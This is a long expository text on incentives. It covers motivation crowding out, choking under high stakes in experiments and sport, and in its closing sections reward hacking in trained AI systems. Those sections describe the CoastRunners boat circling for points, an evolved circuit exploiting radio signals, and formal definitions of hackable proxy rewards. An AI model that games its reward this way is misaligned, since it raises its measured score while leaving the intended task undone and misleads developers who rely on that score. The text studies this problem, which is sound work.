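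In online surveys, people were given a version of the day-care story and asked how they would respond. Their answers mostly favour ordinary deterrence, since respondents said that a fine would make them late less often and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. However, people may predict such reactions badly, as the students who chose to pay 0.1 shekels per answer did.

### Why payment might weaken motivation

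In an early study of this effect, Edward Deci (1971) had college students play with a block puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session, he paid one group for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he paid no one and measured how long the students kept playing when they were free to do something else. The group he had paid spent less time on the puzzle than the unpaid group.

Deci and Richard Ryan explain such results by people's need for autonomy, the feeling that they choose their own actions. A student who works on the puzzle for money feels that the experimenter controls what she does, so the puzzle becomes less attractive to her. Rewards can also make people feel competent, which makes a task more attractive. The theory therefore predicts that praise strengthens interest, and that a reward does little harm if it comes as a surprise or doesn't depend on doing the task.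 Gneezy and Rustichini's review of the early experiments supported all of these predictions.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain the effect without assuming that people need autonomy. In their model, the principal knows something the agent does not, such as how tedious a job is or how well the agent is suited to it. Suppose a worker values the satisfaction of finishing a job at 6 and puts the burden of the effort at 5, so she is willing to do it for nothing. If her manager offers a bonus, she may infer that the job is tedious and raise her estimate of the burden to 8. She then needs a bonus of at least 2, and when it stops she will refuse work that she would once have done for free.

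A manager who knows that a job is tedious has a reason to offer a bonus rather than say nothing, because the worker picks up hints of her own about the job and the manager expects them to put her off. In the model, a manager who understands this never offers a bonus so small that it lowers effort immediately, so the damage appears only after the bonus ends. Explaining why the students paid 0.1 shekels did worse at once requires a further assumption, that people who offer small payments misjudge their effect.

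In a later model, from *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006), people do good partly to be seen as generous, and payment makes others doubt their motives. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 give blood without payment, all of them generous. A payment then attracts 10 more who only want the money, so an observer can be only 75% sure that a donor is generous. If being seen as certainly generous is worth $40 to a donor, and that value falls in proportion to the observer's certainty, she loses $10 of it. A payment of less than $10 does not make up for the loss.

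On this account, payment should do more harm when others are watching. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier (2009) tested this by having people press keys on a computer to earn money for charity. Adding a personal payment made them work harder in private, but not when they had to report their results to others. Concern for reputation could also explain why the pupils collected less, since they knew their totals would be public. It explains the students' test scores less easily, because people are unlikely to take a reasoning test to appear generous.

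### How large the effect is

Psychologists have argued for decades over how often rewards reduce interest. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and found that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. The main exception was when people expected a tangible reward and received it simply for doing the task.

Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan (1999) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 128 experiments. Tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 37th percentile. The reduction was 0.40 for rewards for taking part, 0.36 for completing the task and 0.28 for doing it well. Praise raised the time by 0.33, and unexpected rewards had no significant effect.

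The two sides disagreed largely about which results to group together. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, where people had no interest to lose. In reply, Robert Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron (1999) argued that the category of rewards for good performance covered very different arrangements, and that a reward for meeting a definite standard could leave people's interest unchanged or increase it. Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce (2001) then separated the tasks by interest and found that rewards increased motivation on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced motivation mainly when they were only loosely tied to performance.

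Both sides therefore accept that an expected reward just for doing something enjoyable tends to reduce later interest, and that praise tends to increase it. The dispute matters most for employers that pay for results, and the evidence on such pay is more mixed. Most of these experiments gave the reward once and measured interest soon afterwards. Behaviourists objected as early as 1975 that such a test could not show what repeated rewards do over months.

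Lower interest after a reward ends also does not necessarily mean less effort while it lasts. Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel (2011), in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior*, point out that an incentive can work in the short term and still weaken intrinsic motivation. In the expression above, α would exceed k during the payment, and only the loss of k would remain afterwards.

### Paying people to give blood

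The debate among economists goes back to Richard Titmuss, who argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that payment could reduce the supply of donated blood. Deschamps and Pénin cite early-1970s studies of students in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood offered and larger payments increased it again, as the expression predicts for small and large α.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) ran a field experiment with Swedish students who had never given blood. They invited some to become donors without payment and offered others 50 kronor (about $7). Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered the money. A third group could give the money to charity, and 53% of the women in that group agreed. This supports the reputation account, since a woman who gives the money away can't be suspected of donating blood for it. Payment made no significant difference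 among men, and the result for women needs repeating because it comes from only half of a small sample.

Much larger studies have found that rewards work. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also varied the rewards at some drives experimentally. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of donors whom the Red Cross had to turn away. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have given blood at a nearby drive without a reward, so total supply grew by less than the results at each drive suggested.

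These findings are compatible. The Swedish students were deciding whether to become donors, and they were offered cash. The Red Cross gave goods and gift cards, which people may see as thanks, and many of those who came were already used to donating. In Argentina, Victor Iajya and colleagues (2013) found that higher-value supermarket vouchers increased donations but a low-value voucher did not. There were so few voluntary donors to begin with that the low-value voucher could hardly have driven many away.

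Crowding can also reduce the benefit of a payment without cancelling it. Experimenters have asked people how much physical discomfort they would accept to earn money for a charity, for themselves, or for both. Each kind of reward made people willing to accept more, but the amount the charity received mattered less when they were also paid. In the model's terms, k was greater than zero but less than α. A charity that looked only at the total discomfort people accepted would see no sign of crowding.

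### Differences between people

The same payment can weaken one person's motivation and strengthen another's. In *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives*, Huffman and Bognanno (2018) followed the same paid workers as their incentives changed, and found that even strong incentives weakened other motives. According to Macera, 53% of these workers said they enjoyed the task less after the incentive ended, and 35% said they enjoyed it more. Most earlier field studies had compared separate groups, which makes weakened motives hard to detect when the incentive is strong enough to raise output anyway.

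Some of the 53% may have missed the money, and any job would seem less pleasant without it. The 35% are harder to explain if every reward reduces interest. They may have disliked working under an incentive and felt relieved when it ended, in which case the payment weakened their enjoyment only while it lasted. Other people respond well to the payment itself, for instance because they see a bonus as recognition of their work. For them k is negative, and payment raises effort by more than α.

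Suppose that k is 3 for 60% of a workforce and −1 for the other 40%. A piece rate of 1 lowers each worker's effort by 2 units in the first group and raises it by 2 units in the second, so average effort falls by only 0.4 units. The employer would see almost no response, even though every worker's effort had changed.

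## Why very high stakes can lower performance

High stakes can make someone who is trying hard do worse, which is called choking. Employers who offer a large bonus usually assume that it will make people try harder, and that trying harder will make them do better. Choking is an exception to the second assumption, while the students who worked less for a tiny payment are an exception to the first.

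When an agent chokes under high stakes, the measured result falls, whereas a teacher who games a test or neglects material it doesn't cover still raises the scores. Overoptimisation also lowers quality, but because of errors in the score rather than a failure to perform.

### How more effort can produce less

In the one-task model, output equals effort and effort rises with the reward rate α, so a higher rate always increases output. Very high stakes can lower performance only if they also affect something the agent cannot control. Assuming that too much effort does harm would not explain the drop, because an agent who could choose her effort freely would stop before that point.

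Suppose that only a share h of her effort t turns into output, and that this share falls as the stakes rise:

h = 1/(1 + cα),

where c is how badly pressure affects her. She earns α for each unit of output and effort costs her t²/2, so she chooses t = αh. Her output is ht, or

α/(1 + cα)².

Output is highest at α = 1/c. The table shows the case of c = 1/4.

| α | Share of effort that counts, h | Effort, t | Output |
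|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0.64 |

At a rate of 16 she works four times as hard as at a rate of 1 but produces the same amount. A researcher who compared only those two rates would conclude that pay had no effect on her output. Comparing 1 with 4 would suggest that higher pay raises output, and comparing 4 with 16 would suggest that it lowers output. The results of experiments on choking therefore depend heavily on which stakes the researchers choose.

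### What pressure might do

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why h might fall. The oldest is arousal, meaning how alert and tense someone is. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained rodents to avoid a compartment that gave them electric shocks. The animals learned fastest when the shocks were moderate, except on the easiest version of the task, where stronger shocks made them learn faster. Later psychologists generalised this into a law that performance rises with arousal up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak comes at a lower level of arousal for harder tasks.

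As an explanation, the law is weak because nobody knows in advance where the peak lies. If a large reward improves performance, the person must have been below the peak, and if it does harm, she must have been above it. It also says little about what goes wrong. Three other accounts are more specific:

- Conscious control. A skilled golfer swings without thinking about her arms. If a lot depends on the shot, she may start to watch her own movements, and deliberate control is slower and clumsier than habit. Roy Baumeister proposed this account in 1984.
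- Narrowed attention. People who badly want to succeed concentrate on what seems most relevant, which makes them less likely to notice an unusual solution. In an experiment from the 1970s, Kenneth McGraw and John McCullers found that offering money made it harder for people to abandon a method that had stopped working.
- Distraction. Someone who keeps thinking about the money, or about losing it, has less attention left for the task.

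These accounts predict that high stakes will harm different kinds of task. Conscious control should harm practised physical skills, narrowed attention should harm creative work, and distraction should harm tasks that require holding several things in mind. None of them gives a reason to expect high stakes to harm a task that needs only effort.

### Six games in rural India

Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known test of these ideas and give the detailed results in a working paper, *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*. In the abstract of the published version (2009), they also conclude that very high rewards harmed performance "with some important exceptions".

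The researchers ran the experiment in a rural town in India so that they could offer very large rewards on a modest budget. Local assistants who did not know the hypothesis tested 87 residents one at a time. The residents averaged 5.6 years of schooling, and about half owned a bicycle. Each person played six games in random order, earning the full prize in each game for a "very good" result, half for a "good" one and nothing otherwise. The researchers randomly assigned each person a full prize of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game.

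The average person in rural India spent about 495 rupees a month. Someone offered the highest prize could earn most of that from a single game, and nearly five months' spending from all six.

The researchers chose games that drew on different abilities. In Packing Quarters, players had four minutes to fit nine quarter-circles of metal into a frame, and the pieces fit only in an unusual arrangement. In Simon, players repeated a sequence of lights flashed by an electronic toy. In the digits game, an assistant read out numbers, stopped without warning and asked for the last three. The other three games tested physical skill: steering a steel ball past holes in a tilting board, throwing balls at a target, and moving a ball along two rods. The table shows players' earnings as a share of the maximum possible.

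| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | 26.8% | 38.3% | 5.2% |
| Simon | 48.2% | 46.7% | 24.2% |
| Last three digits | 53.6% | 55.0% | 39.7% |
| Labyrinth (tilting board) | 42.9% | 26.7% | 15.6% |
| Dart Ball (target) | 17.9% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Roll-Up (two rods) | 23.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% |
| All six | 35.4% | 36.7% | 19.5% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made no significant difference overall, but raising it to 400 cut the share by nearly half. The proportion of games with a "very good" result fell even more sharply, from 25.6% at the lowest prize to 22.2% at the middle one and 6.3% at the highest. At the highest prize, nobody solved Packing Quarters quickly enough to earn the full amount. The researchers paid each person about 470 rupees on average at the highest prize, over 50 times the average at the lowest, which was less than 9 rupees.

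The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for individual games are much less certain, because each group had only about 29 people. When Ariely and colleagues compared the highest prize with the other two combined, the fall in earnings was statistically significant in three games. In Dart Ball, people playing for 400 rupees did slightly better than those playing for 4.

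The researchers had expected high prizes to harm physical skill and creativity but not performance in the two memory games, where they thought motivated people would concentrate for longer. But performance in those games fell too. The researchers suggest that the highest prize may have raised arousal beyond the level at which performance peaks, even though that level should be higher for such games. However, the arousal law always allows this kind of explanation. Distraction explains the result more directly, since a person thinking about a month's income will find it hard to remember digits.

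Some of the fall in performance might also have come from people trying less. A player who had already won 400 rupees in her first game may have cared less about the remaining five. The experiment did not measure effort separately, so it cannot rule this out. These people would also rarely be offered so much money in a game, and the strangeness of the offer may have unsettled them as much as its size.

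### Adding numbers, pressing keys and facing an audience

Ariely and colleagues addressed the question of effort in a second experiment, which included a task that required only effort. They recruited 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) near the end of the semester, when students tend to be short of money. In that task, students pressed two keys alternately as many times as possible in four minutes. In the other, they had four minutes to work through up to 20 grids of 12 numbers, finding the two numbers in each grid that added up to 10.

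After an unpaid practice round, each student did both tasks at low stakes and at high stakes. Half started with low stakes and half with high stakes. At low stakes, a student earned nothing for nine grids or fewer, $15 for ten, and $1.50 for each further grid, up to $30. The key-pressing task had a similar scheme, starting at 600 alternations. The high stakes were ten times larger, so a student could earn $300 in four minutes.

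At high stakes, the students pressed keys faster and earned a much larger share of the money available for that task, but they did worse at adding. This contrast is the paper's strongest evidence that people choke under pressure, because the same students, offered the same money, clearly tried harder on the task that required only effort. It made no difference whether students faced the high or the low stakes first. This counts against the explanation that students took a large reward as a sign that the task was hard, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, because those who had already done the task at low stakes should then have been less affected.

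The statistics reported by Ariely and colleagues need some care because the researchers seem to have treated each student's four results as if they came from four different people. A test's degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information it uses to estimate random variation. A test that compares 24 people with themselves can have at most 23, but they report 91. The 24 students provided 96 results in total, and subtracting the five quantities in the analysis leaves 91.

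The mistake probably matters little. The reported fall in earnings from adding had a p-value of 0.014, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.4% of the time if stakes had no effect. With 23 degrees of freedom, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.02. A proper comparison would also account for how good each student is at adding, which might strengthen the result. On the other measure, whether students reached ten grids, the fall was only borderline significant even in the original analysis (p = 0.056). The greater weakness is that the result depends on 24 students from one university.

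The third experiment raised the stakes with an audience instead of more money. At the University of Chicago, 39 students solved anagrams in sets of three, with one minute for each set. Sometimes everyone worked privately, and sometimes one student, chosen at random, stood up and worked in front of the others. Students earned 33 cents per anagram either way. They solved an average of 1.16 anagrams per set in private and 0.67 in public, a fall of 42%. The audience affected men and women equally.

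This effect is large, but it is not evidence about incentive strength, because α was the same in both conditions. Working in public also changed more than the social stakes. The student had to stand beside the experimenter and read from an enlarged sheet, which might be awkward even for someone who did not care what the others thought.

### A larger test in Chile

Macera repeated the adding task with 293 students in Chile between 2015 and 2020, using almost the same rules, including the four-minute limit and the ten-grid threshold. The low stake paid about $13 for ten grids and $1.60 for each one after that, and the high stake paid ten times as much. A student who solved all 20 grids at the high stake would have earned about $300, roughly what a research assistant there earned in a month.

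The closest comparison with MIT is the group of 144 students who knew nothing about the task when they signed up and had only a short practice round. They solved an average of 6.18 grids at the low stake and 5.82 at the high stake, which was ten times as large. This 6% fall was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 3%, which rules out a large benefit but neither confirms nor excludes moderate choking.

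Half of these students did worse at the high stake, by an average of 2.9 grids, and 40% did better, by an average of 2.7. Macera takes this as evidence that people respond very differently to pressure. But some of the random grids were easier than others, so most students would have scored differently in two rounds even at the same stake. If the stakes had no effect on anyone, about as many students would improve as get worse, and the actual split is not far from that.

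A follow-up gives some support to Macera's reading. Eighty of the students repeated the study after six days to practise at home. Those who had done worse at the high stake the first time improved their response to it by about 2.2 grids, but some of that would happen by chance, because an unlucky round is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Those who had done better at the high stake still did better the second time. If their first result had been luck, much of the advantage should have disappeared.

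The payment scheme creates another difficulty. Only 16% of the students reached ten grids at the low stake and 12.5% at the high stake, so most earned no bonus in either round. After solving about five grids in the practice round, many must have known that ten was out of reach. They had little to gain from one more correct answer at either stake, so some may not have felt much pressure or much temptation to try harder.

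### Selection and practice

Macera mainly set out to test whether ordinary hiring and training protect people from choking. One group of 84 students answered a flyer asking whether they were fast at adding numbers, and received a description of the task before they enrolled. Another 65 answered the general flyer but could practise for up to 20 minutes before the paid rounds, and used about 12 minutes on average.

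| Group | Grids solved at the low stake | Grids solved at the high stake | Students who did worse at the high stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection or practice | 6.18 | 5.82 | 50% |
| Chose a study on mathematical skills | 7.43 | 8.30 | 33% |
| Practised beforehand | 6.26 | 6.79 | 31% |

The group that chose the maths study performed 12% better at the high stake than at the low stake, and the group that practised performed 9% better. Both responses differed significantly from the first group's.

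The comparison for selection could not be randomised because its purpose was to see who would come forward. The students who answered the maths flyer were better at the task from the start, and 42% of them were women, compared with 62% in the first group. They may have been calmer under pressure or enjoyed arithmetic. They were also closer to the ten-grid threshold, and about 30% of them reached it at the low stake. The higher reward therefore gave them a stronger reason to try harder, and they might have responded more than the first group even if pressure affected them just as badly. Macera adjusted for each student's general ability to solve grids, but not for how much the larger reward was worth to them.

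The evidence for practice is better because Macera assigned it at random, although only in the later sessions. More than half of the group without practice took part in 2015, when nobody in the practice group did. Practice made almost no difference at the low stake, where the two groups solved 6.26 and 6.18 grids. It helped only at the high stake, as we would expect if practice protects people from pressure rather than just making them better at adding.

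In the expression for output, practice would reduce c. If it lowered c from 1/4 to 1/16, output would peak at a pay rate of 16 instead of 4. Raising the rate from 4 to 16 would then increase output from 2.56 to 4, whereas before practice it would have lowered output.

The result also bears on why people choke. Practice should help if the cause is distraction, because a familiar task takes up less attention. It might make people more vulnerable if the cause is conscious control, by turning the task into a habit that self-consciousness can disrupt. Macera's result fits distraction better, though 12 minutes of practice is hardly enough to form a habit. Students who had practised solved the first few grids about nine seconds faster at the high stake than at the low one, while those who chose the maths study kept working until closer to the end of the four minutes. Macera had not planned these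 comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

Practice under pressure may work even better. Psychologists have found that people who rehearse maths problems, golf putts or dart throws under mild pressure perform less poorly when the stakes rise. However, the benefits of the two remedies do not fully add together. Macera gave 20 minutes of practice to another 31 students recruited with the maths flyer, and the practice improved their response to high stakes less than it had for students recruited in the ordinary way.

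### A month's income for the right answer

People sometimes fail to improve under high stakes because they do not know how to do the task. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether large rewards would correct well-known errors of reasoning. They randomly offered each of 1,236 university students in Nairobi, Kenya, either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130) for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

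Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.

Other questions involved probability. In one, 1% of women screened at the age of 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Students had to state how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. Among 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it would test positive, so the answer is about 8%. People usually guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. An easier version gave numbers of women instead of percentages.

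In a third kind of question, students had to say which of four cards they needed to turn over to check a rule, such as "all cards with an even number are green on the other side". The easier version had the same logic but was about the minimum age for drinking in a bar.

Students spent 39% longer on each question when the stake was high. The table shows how much their answers improved. The lower ends of the intervals are approximations calculated from the published estimates.

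| Question | Correct at 130 shillings | Correct at 13,000 shillings | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% | +10 (2 to 18) |
| Probability, in percentages | 11% | 8% | −3 (−9 to 4) |
| Probability, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% | +8 (−3 to 18) |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% | −5 (−13 to 3) |
| Card rule, drinking age | 59% | 62% | +3 (−8 to 14) |

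Performance improved significantly only on the questions with a tempting wrong answer. When students made estimates after seeing an arbitrary number, the number influenced them just as much at the high stake as at the low one. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. Their average prediction was an improvement of about 25% between the two stakes, which was larger than the actual effect.

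Enke and colleagues think the students mostly did not know how to approach the problem. Extra effort helps someone who hastily answers that the ball costs 10 shillings, since checking the sum can reveal the mistake, but thinking for longer will not show someone why the rarity of a disease matters. Among students facing the same stake, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer.

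In this case, high stakes led to more effort but no better results, and choking isn't needed to explain this. In the earlier expression, h would be close to zero for these students at every stake instead of falling as the stakes rose. The remedy is also different, because a principal could get better work from staff who choke by paying them less, but would have to train staff who lack the necessary skill, since lower pay would only save money.

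The Nairobi results don't rule out some harm on the abstract questions, where the intervals allow for a fall of about 9 or 13 percentage points. But there was no sign of harm across all the questions, even though the reward was about as large, relative to normal spending, as the highest prize for a game in India. The conditions may explain the difference. The Nairobi students were used to exams and had far more time than they needed, so a student who lost her train of thought could start again, whereas a moment's lapse in the Indian games could end a turn. Some of the extra time the Nairobi students took may have been distraction rather than effort.

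### Monkeys offered a jackpot

Adam Smoulder and colleagues reported in 2021 that three rhesus monkeys choked in much the same way as people, which suggests that choking does not come only from fear of embarrassment or from thinking about what a large sum could buy. The monkeys had to reach quickly and accurately for a target after a signal told them how large the reward for success would be. They succeeded more often as the reward grew from small to large, but less often when it was a rare and exceptionally large jackpot. Many of the failures at the jackpot came from reaching too cautiously.

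In *A Neural Basis of Choking Under Pressure* (2024), Smoulder and colleagues looked for the cause by recording brain cells in monkeys' motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The monkeys saw the target before they were allowed to move, and while they waited, the cells' activity formed a pattern that depended on the direction of the coming reach. The more these patterns differ between directions, the better prepared the movement is.

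The patterns of brain activity during preparation became more distinct as the reward rose from small to large. At the jackpot they became harder to tell apart, so the preparation had weakened before the monkey began to move. Smoulder and colleagues describe the reward as pushing brain activity into the range that is best for performance and then past it. The old idea that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal therefore has a physical form that researchers can measure, at least for reaching movements.

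The recordings do not show what caused the change in the motor cortex. Caution, distraction or general excitement might begin elsewhere in the brain and weaken the preparation for a movement. There is also little reason to think that the same cells are involved when a student adds numbers. But the experiments show that an agent can choke without caring about its reputation or understanding money, so choking is not confined to people.

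### Pressure in professional sport

In sport, researchers can observe experts attempting the same task thousands of times with a great deal at stake, which they cannot do in a laboratory. Free throws in basketball are especially useful because the distance never changes and nobody may interfere with the shot. One study of elite Australian players found that they made fewer free throws in games than in training. But players are also more tired in games, so pressure may not be the only reason.

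A better comparison is between free throws in the same kind of game. Zheng Cao, Joseph Price and Daniel Stone (2011) used US National Basketball Association records and found that players shot 5 to 10 percentage points worse than usual in the final seconds of very close games. But they found no such fall when the score was level, and no effect of attendance or of playing in the more important postseason games. It is hard to see why pressure would make players shoot worse when they are one point behind but not when the score is level.

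Daniel Hickman and Neil Metz (2015) studied putts on the final hole of professional golf tournaments, where each player's position determines the prize. Players were less likely to make a putt when more money depended on it. In German football, however, Thomas Dohmen (2008) found that penalty takers missed the goal more often in front of their home crowd, but not when the kick mattered more to the result. The evidence from sport therefore shows that professionals can perform worse under pressure, but studies differ on whether the size of the reward, the score or the audience is responsible.

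People who regularly choke in important matches are unlikely to have careers as professional athletes, so studies of professionals probably understate how badly the same pressure would affect others. This fits research on darts, in which amateurs and young players did noticeably worse at decisive moments while professionals were less affected. But professionals have also practised far more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of selection. Neither fully protects against pressure, since a 2024 study of alpine skiing found signs of it even among world champions.

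Macera suspects that selection makes choking more common in sport than in most workplaces. A club will keep a brilliant striker who sometimes misses important penalties, because few others can replace him. An employer can more easily replace someone who works badly under a large bonus, or move them to a job with steadier pay. For the same reason, Macera suspects that firms which screen and train their staff would see larger benefits than the experiment did. A bonus that depends on a year's work should also produce less choking than a prize for four minutes of adding, because one bad afternoon matters less.

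A study of exams by Ghazala Azmat, Caterina Calsamiglia and Nagore Iriberri (2016) found that girls did better than boys on average, but that their lead shrank as the exams counted for more. The boys may have tried harder when it mattered, or the girls may have suffered more from the pressure, and we cannot tell which from the change in the gap alone. Either way, a school has to teach the pupils it has, so it cannot select the ones who stay calm. It can offer pupils practice under exam conditions or make each exam count for less.

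## How training on a reward produces reward hacking

Unlike choking, reward hacking raises the measured result while the intended task goes undone. The best-known early example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and was described in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting closer to the finish. OpenAI's researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score would require a good race. The system they trained found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the system scored about 20% more on average than human players.

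### How training reinforces a flaw

Suppose that in a simplified version of the game the system can wander about for 0 points, finish the race for 10 or circle for 12. It has one parameter for each behaviour, and a behaviour becomes more probable as its parameter rises relative to the others. On average, an update changes a behaviour's parameter in proportion to

p × (R − R̄),

where p is the probability that the system tries the behaviour, R is the points it earns, and R̄ is the system's current average. The table shows this quantity at two stages of training, with invented probabilities.

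| Behaviour | Points | Early probability | Early change | Later probability | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 0 | 94% | −0.58 | 0% | 0 |
| Finishing the race | 10 | 5% | +0.47 | 90% | −0.18 |
| Circling | 12 | 1% | +0.11 | 10% | +0.18 |

At the early stage, the average score is 0.62 points, and finishing and circling both earn much more than that. Training mostly promotes finishing, because the system tries it more often. A developer checking the results at this stage would see the score and the racing improve together. At the later stage, the average is 10.2 points and finishing earns less than that, so each update makes finishing less likely. Nothing in the calculation refers to the race, so training reinforces circling just as it would reinforce a better racing line.

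Training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the system never tries, so a flaw in the reward can stay harmless for a long time, until the system happens to exploit it. This is more likely to happen if the system explores more or is more capable.

Other methods of optimisation produce the same failure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an electronic circuit that researchers evolved by repeated selection to produce its own oscillating signal. The circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The paper also describes experiments in which true performance first rose with the reward, then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising. Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five of them.

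### Payment promised in a prompt

Some people offer language models a tip for a good answer, or threaten them. Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested both tactics in a 2025 report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?*, by adding promises or threats to difficult multiple-choice questions they gave to several models. Neither generally had a significant effect on how many questions a model answered correctly. The added wording improved results on some questions and worsened them on others, and the researchers could not tell in advance which questions it would help.

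A promised tip is only part of the text the model receives. Unlike a training reward, it does not change the model's parameters, and no later update depends on whether the user pays.

A promise could still affect a model's answers, because models learn from human writing, in which people often try harder for money. The 2025 tests suggest that any such effect is small on hard questions. But a model that doesn't know the answer to a question can gain little from trying harder, as was true of the students in Nairobi on the probability questions. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about tasks where a longer or more careful answer would help.

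### When a reward can be hacked

Researchers call an imperfect reward a proxy, because it stands in for the true reward, which represents what the principal values. Skalse and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the system could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

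J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition does not require π′ to be the best policy for the proxy, because training often stops at a suboptimal policy.

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The developer may leave a room out of the reward, or ignore differences in how much the rooms matter. Either simplification can be safe or unsafe, depending on the rooms' reward values.

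| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Reward for each | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No combination scores more than another that is worth more |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic scores more than the other two rooms together, but is worth less |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score more than the kitchen, but are worth less |

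The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random, as trained policies usually do. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average reward of 0.5 and produces a true value of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns no reward but produces a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a system can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The reason resembles Baker's picture of value and measure as two arrows. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of possible behaviour. If the two directions differ,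 some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. This is true even among policies that score close to the maximum. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, as it is for a robot that never acts at random.

This standard is so strict that almost every performance measure fails it, including any school test. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. Their definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true reward. This possibility makes the proxy hackable, although training for clean dishes is very unlikely to pass through such a policy.

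A rival definition is based on how much harm the optimisation does. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy, as a sensible developer's choice would be. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition fits better with what developers worry about because it ignores small reversals among policies that all improve on the base. However, it also excludes cases where a system forgoes most of the possible gain but still does better than the base policy.

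### Rewards that omit something of value

Developers often leave things out of a reward because they are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm this can do. In its model, the principal values several attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

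Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, but the reward includes only revenue and engagement quality. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being and gradually trades them for the two rewarded attributes.

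| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The reward rises throughout, while true value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. In the last step, the system trades all the remaining diversity and well-being for 0.14 more reward.

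Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the system could give up a little of it to get more of a rewarded attribute. This need not be a disaster by itself, because the lowest level may be tolerable and the gains may outweigh the losses.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which true value falls without limit. It is enough that:

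- one more unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, is worth less and less as the attribute grows, and eventually almost nothing;
- each attribute adds to true value and uses resources independently of the others, and the resource cost of another unit never becomes negligible;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and the system keeps optimising until the reward reaches its limit.

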